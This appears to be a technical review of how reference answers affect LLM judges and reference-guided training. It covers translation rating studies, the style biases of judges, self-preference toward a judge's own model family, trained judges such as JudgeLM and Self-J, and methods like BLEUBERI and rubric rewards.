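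Ma and colleagues then ran a better test, in which professional translators corrected each machine translation while seeing only that translation and the source text. Crowd workers rated the same machine translations twice, once against an ordinary human reference and once against the corrected version, with at least 15 ratings each time. The corrected version is the human equivalent of a response-adapted reference. A good translation with unusual wording should score low against the ordinary reference and high against the corrected one.

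Almost none did. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for the Chinese sentences and 0.854 for 70 English sentences translated into Spanish. BLEU, which does reward shared wording, correlated with the scores against corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588. Two translations stood out. One had a faulty reference. In the other, the machine translated "a straightforward man" as *un hombre sencillo* (a simple man), while the reference had *un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues consider both phrases correct.

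Human raters therefore seem able to look past wording when two texts should mean the same thing, though correlations of this size don't rule out a small bias. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) later raised the possibility that raters at WMT 2019, an annual translation competition, marked down one human translation for differing from another. None of these studies tested anything as open-ended as a story. Translation is also the task on which human references helped GPT-4 most, so human raters and AI judges may handle references well on the same tasks.

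### The style of the reference

Automatic metrics can't do this, so the style of a correct reference can determine which system scores highest. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) studied "translationese", the slightly unnatural language translators produce when they follow the source text's word order. They had linguists paraphrase the German references for WMT 2019 as much as possible without changing the meaning.

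Three translation systems were scored with BLEU against both kinds of reference. The second and third systems had extra training or editing that made their German more natural.

| Scored by | Basic system | With automatic post-editing | With back-translated training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

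BLEU ranked the worst system first when it used the standard reference, but its ranking agreed with people's when it used the paraphrased one, although the scores differed only slightly. Paraphrasing raised BLEU's Kendall correlation with human ratings from 0.72 to 0.79 across 22 competition systems.

The matching phrases help explain the change. Against the standard references, the winning system's most frequent match was ", sagte er." (", he said."), with 28 matches. Against the paraphrases, the top matches were phrases that carry the content of a sentence, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". With the paraphrases, a response no longer earned credit for sharing stock phrases and sentence structure with the reference.

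Human raters scored the paraphrases lower for accuracy than the originals (81.8 against 85.3), yet the paraphrases worked better as references for ranking systems. Giving BLEU two standard references barely helped, because both were translationese. Adding references from several chat models may help just as little, because the models write in similar styles. *CLEV* (2025) also reports that including several valid answers in the prompt can confuse AI judges.

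References have also become less reliable as a standard of quality. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined how human references ranked against machine translations when experts marked errors in both. The references ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. A response may therefore differ from such a reference because it is better.

Unlike BLEU, a language model judge can discount style, but many judges strongly prefer some styles. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 paper unrelated to the earlier study of short factual answers with the same title, tested five judges on pairs of answers with identical content, one formatted in markdown and the other in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, and two people chose it 57% of the time on average.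 The experiment had no references, so it is unknown whether a plain-prose reference would weaken this preference or a markdown one would strengthen it.

### Does a judge's own reference favour its own family?

Style matters most for self-generated references. If the judge's model also wrote one of the candidates, that candidate will probably resemble the reference in wording, format and choice of content. A judge that relies on similarity to the reference would then favour responses from its own model or related ones, even when the other response is just as good.

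Judges may favor their own answers even without a reference. Recent measurements of this self-preference disagree, largely because a model that ranks its own answers first may be right. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked medical answers, and each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels and with unrelated judges, and found excess preference for the judge's own model family in most cases. *CAREBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient toward their own families.

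*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) detected no family preference after removing differences in quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), an apparent preference disappeared after similar corrections. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the opposite bias in Llama 3 8B, which marked its own responses down. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews this literature and describes the effect as real but small, varied and mostly due to style.

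Removing differences in style doesn't remove all of a judge's self-preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), the judge paraphrased the answers so that a common style would hide who wrote them, but harmful self-preference increased. With the styles alike, the judges seem to have favoured answers that agreed with their own opinion. A self-generated reference puts both the judge's style and its opinion into the prompt, so rewriting the reference in neutral language would probably remove only part of the bias.

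The closest measurement of how references change self-preference comes from image captioning. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images, then score one another's captions and their own, with and without human-written references. They measured the gap between each judge's score for its own captions and the other judges' scores for them, after adjusting for how generously each judge scored. All 12 judges favoured their own captions in both conditions. References widened the gap for at least six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 1.84 to 2.64), and narrowed it for at least four, including GPT-4o (from 1.08 to 0.55).

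These figures are in standard deviations, calculated separately for each condition. They show which judges stand out from the rest, so they could fail to reflect a fall in favouritism that was equal across all judges. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little self-preference when judges had the correct answer to a question about a passage, but judging such answers depends little on taste.

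*No Free Labels* has the nearest evidence on references the judge writes itself. In that study, judges were especially likely to accept their own wrong answers when they graded with their own reference or with none. That finding concerns shared mistakes, and no published study seems to have measured how self-written references affect the choice between equally good responses. The usual accuracy benchmarks would not reveal this effect. On MT-Bench, for example, a GPT-4 judge that favored GPT-4's responses would often be right, because those were usually better.

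A proper test needs pairs of responses that people rate as equal, with one response in each pair from the judge's own model. The judge would see each pair with no reference, with a reference it wrote itself, and with one from an unrelated model, and the researcher would count how often it picked its own model's response in each case. The test should also include revised references, because a reviser may barely change a response from its own model but heavily rewrite another model's, in which case revised references would not be neutral either.

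## Training judges and models with reference answers

The judges described so far were mostly general chat models whose prompts explained how to use a reference. Developers can also train a judge to use one, or use a reference-guided judge to train other models. A bad reference can do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because a model trained on the resulting verdicts carries the error into its later answers.

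### Do trained judges come to need a reference?

Seungone Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus, an open judge they released in 2023, on prompts that always included a reference answer deserving the top score. Prometheus scores 47.7% on LLMBar-Adversarial without a reference and 59.7% with one from GPT-4. The information in the reference may explain part of this 12-point gap. The rest may arise because Prometheus was never trained to judge without a reference.

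Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) ran an experiment in *JudgeLM* that helps separate the two. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter judge on 3,500 of GPT-4's verdicts: one without references, one with them, and one with a random mixture, a method they call "reference drop". They then tested each version with and without references on 5,000 pairs. The table shows how often the judge agreed with GPT-4.

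| Training prompts | Tested without references (%) | Tested with references (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never a reference | 75.9 | 73.1 |
| Always a reference | 75.7 | 80.2 |
| Mixed | 76.9 | 80.4 |

Comparing figures within a column is safer than comparing them across a row, because the two columns may use different labels. GPT-4 judged each pair once with a reference and once without, and its scores usually differed.

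In Zhu and colleagues' results, only the judge trained without references did poorly when the format changed, although they conclude that a judge trained in either format does poorly in the other. Without references, the judge trained with them did almost exactly as well as the judge that had never seen one (75.7% and 75.9%), so it had not become dependent on them. Given references, the judge trained without them did seven points worse than the judge trained with them. It also became more biased by position, leaning toward the first response on 29.4% of pairs, up from 19.8%. Two other trained judges, PandaLM and Auto-J, also agreed with GPT-4 less when they had references.

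Mixed training may have made the full-size judges one to three points worse at judging without a reference, though the small experiment showed no such drop. These judges were trained on 100,000 verdicts with mixed references, and on copies of the training pairs in swapped order. Without a reference, they agreed with GPT-4 on 81.1% of pairs at 7 billion parameters, 84.3% at 13 billion and 89.0% at 33 billion. Versions trained on the same amount of data without these additions agreed on 83.7%, 85.9% and 90.1%.

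Another test hid the reference inside an unrelated paragraph. The 33B judge's agreement fell from 89.3% with a clean reference to 87.8% with 50 words of padding and 85.6% with 400. Its agreement was 89.0% with no reference, so if the labels are comparable, the judge did worse with a padded reference than with none. Zhu and colleagues present the results as a sign that the judge can find a reference in messy text.

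They also see an advantage in letting users change the judge's preferences by swapping the reference, without retraining. This is useful to a company with a house style, but it is a risk when judging adherence, because the judge's preferences can change while the instruction stays the same.

### Teaching a judge to do without the reference

References are often available during training but not afterwards. In *Self-Judge*, Ye and Ng (2024) use them to train Self-J, a judge that can score answers without references. A chat model answers 30,000 instructions, then scores its own answers from 1 to 10 using GPT-4's answers as references. Ye and Ng combine each score with a measure of how similar the model's answer is in meaning to GPT-4's, and train Self-J to predict the combined score.

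The judge plays two roles during training. As teacher it sees the instruction x, the response y′ and the reference y, and as student it sees only x and y′. For a target score z, the loss is

loss = −log p(z | x, y′, y) − β log p(z | x, y′) + γ KL[p(z | x, y′) ‖ p(z | x, y′, y)]

The first two terms train each role to predict the score. The third, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, pulls the student's predictions toward the teacher's. Ye and Ng set β to 2 and γ to 0.3.

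They compared several scorers with GPT-4 on answers to 850 instructions. The table gives average correlations over five chat models.

| Scorer | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| The chat model itself, untrained as a judge | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Trained judge, student role only | not reported | 0.55 |
| Self-J | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The untrained models depended on the reference far more than the trained judge did. However, GPT-4 had the same references when it produced the scores used as the standard, which favours any scorer that also sees them. The teacher adds about 0.04 in the right-hand column, which is the fairer comparison, and 0.06 on a larger set that includes AlpacaEval's instructions.

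That gain didn't clearly make the judge better at choosing among answers to the same instruction. Ye and Ng had WizardLM-13B write 32 answers to each AlpacaEval instruction and kept the one their judge scored highest. Choosing with Self-J raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.0% to 15.9%. A simpler judge, trained only on the reference-guided scores without a teacher or similarity measure, raised it to 17.2%. Ye and Ng point out that this task never requires comparing scores across instructions. Pairwise judging doesn't either, so their correlations may be weak evidence of how well a judge does it.

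### A model that grades its own practice

Shi and colleagues used references to train chat models in two stages. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had only basic instruction training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference for each of 60,000 instructions, for about $40 in total. In the first stage, the models learned to imitate these references.

In the second stage, each model wrote five answers per instruction and compared all ten possible pairs itself, using the RefEval prompt and DeepSeek-V3's reference. This took 600,000 comparisons. The answers with the best and worst average results became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one:

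loss = −log σ(β[log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, p₀ is that probability before this stage, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Papers on DPO call the starting model the "reference model", which is unrelated to reference answers.

Averaging over several comparisons cancels many of the judge's random mistakes, but not the effect of a reference that misreads the instruction, because such a reference can push all ten verdicts the same way.

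The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores and Arena-Hard scores. ArmoRM is a reward model, a separate network trained on preference data to score answers.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-V3 | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| + DPO, ROUGE scores | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
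| + DPO, own verdicts, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| + DPO, own verdicts, reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| + DPO, ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Giving the judge a reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points and brought self-judging level with ArmoRM, without the preference data that a reward model needs. But 70% to 87% of the second stage's gain came without any reference in the judge's prompt. On Arena-Hard, the error margins with and without a reference overlap for both models.

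The comparison may understate the value of references, since the "reference-free" judge had just learned to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to the same instructions.

### Weaker references and creative tasks

Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama run with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3.

| Llama-3-8B with GPT-4o-mini's references | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
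| Imitation | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| + DPO, own verdicts, no reference | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| + DPO, own verdicts, reference | 44.4 | 58.3 |

They take this as evidence that reference-guided judging helps no matter who writes the references. The results support that, but the sizes of the gains are strange. The weaker references added 16.6 points on Arena-Hard, more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's, but only 1.8 on AlpacaEval. Reference-free judging added 1.0 point on Arena-Hard, compared with 11.6 in the first experiment. An unusually poor reference-free run would explain both the 16.6 and the 1.0, and repeating the training with different random seeds would test this.

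On AlpacaEval, the choice of reference writer mattered mostly at the imitation stage. The final models differ by 28.7 points, and 25.2 points of that gap existed before judging began.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the benchmark instructions into four types. Reference-guided judging helped both models substantially on coding and maths. On creative tasks it helped Llama considerably but Qwen less. The Qwen result fits the one-to-many problem. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama avoided this problem because its more extensive earlier training had taught it to use references on open-ended tasks. This is only a guess, because the two models differ in many ways. DeepSeek-V3's references helped both models slightly more on AlpacaEval than on Arena-Hard, even though AlpacaEval has more open-ended instructions.

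### Rewarding shared words

Training may not need a judge if the reference is good enough. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewarded models directly for BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference. The model writes eight answers to an instruction, and training makes those with above-average BLEU scores more likely.

Scoring answers by BLEU against a reference sounds like a bad idea. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a band has released two albums, and the question is how many it would have if it released two more. The correct answer, "4", scores zero against a reference written as a full sentence, while the useless fragment "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" scores 0.52.

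BLEU does better over many ordinary requests. On 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous chat models, BLEU with five model-written references matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched it 65.1% of the time, and two strong reward models matched it 76.7% and 77.6% of the time.

Chang and colleagues then trained three models on the 5,000 instructions for which the models' first attempts had the lowest BLEU scores. The table gives averages over four chat benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4.1 mini. The starting Llama model had already trained on a larger set of answers that included these.

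| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as BLEU | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked almost as well as training with the reward model, and the comparison with random rewards shows that the gains weren't just an effect of extra training. But imitating the same references for an equal number of steps did better on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama. Equal steps don't mean equal computation, because the BLEU method also has to generate answers. These results give little reason to think that rewarding word overlap with a reference works better than imitating it. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a judge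 with a reference beat ROUGE, a measure similar to BLEU, by 6.6 to 19.1 points.

The choice of reference writer had a large effect, and better models did not always produce better references for training. In a smaller run with Qwen2.5-7B, training with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to an average score of 42.4, and references from Llama-3.1-8B led to 41.9. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then at the top of the Chatbot Arena rankings, led to 34.6, barely above the untrained model. This is probably because Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512. The dataset's original answers, many of them written by people, led to the highest score, 45.3, which also beat using five references together.

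Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-trained models. The first rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the second did so in 52.5%. The second therefore preferred the reward-trained model's answer almost half the time.

### Better adherence or a more familiar style?

All the benchmark scores in these training studies come from other model judges that assess general quality, and the judges on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard were OpenAI models. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 and 94.9 on these two benchmarks, so a model trained toward its answers could improve by following instructions better, by adopting its tone and formatting, or both. Adjusting scores for length controls for only one stylistic feature.

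Copied wording can't be the main source of the gains, because ROUGE rewards it more directly than a judge does, yet helped less. Chang and colleagues also found a benefit that doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. When a program checked the claims in long answers against web searches, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than the reward-trained version on two of three datasets and about equal on the third. However, an answer can make accurate claims and still ignore the instruction.

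A trained model can also develop habits that don't come from the references. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", which appears in fewer than 1% of the references.

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues report scores on a test such as IFEval, in which a program checks requirements like a minimum word count. Running the trained models through such a test would take little compute. If reference-guided training also beat reference-free training on that test, style could not explain the advantage, at least for requirements that a program can check.

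### Turning references into rubrics

Keeping the reference away from the judge that gives the reward can reduce the influence of style. A model can turn the reference into a list of criteria beforehand, and the judge then scores each answer against the list. Shi and colleagues place two 2025 papers in this line of work, *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal and colleagues and *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* by Huang and colleagues. The papers use reference information either to build rubrics or in place of other supervision.

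A good rubric for the request for three health tips would require three tips on any topics, while a bad one would require a tip about sleep because the reference had one. The reference would then narrow the task as it does in a judge's prompt, but less visibly, because the judge would see only the requirement and not the sample answer it came from. Asgari and colleagues' security reports, where model-written checks rejected nearly all the correct work, suggest that this risk is real. A developer can at least read the criteria before training and delete any that the instruction doesn't support.
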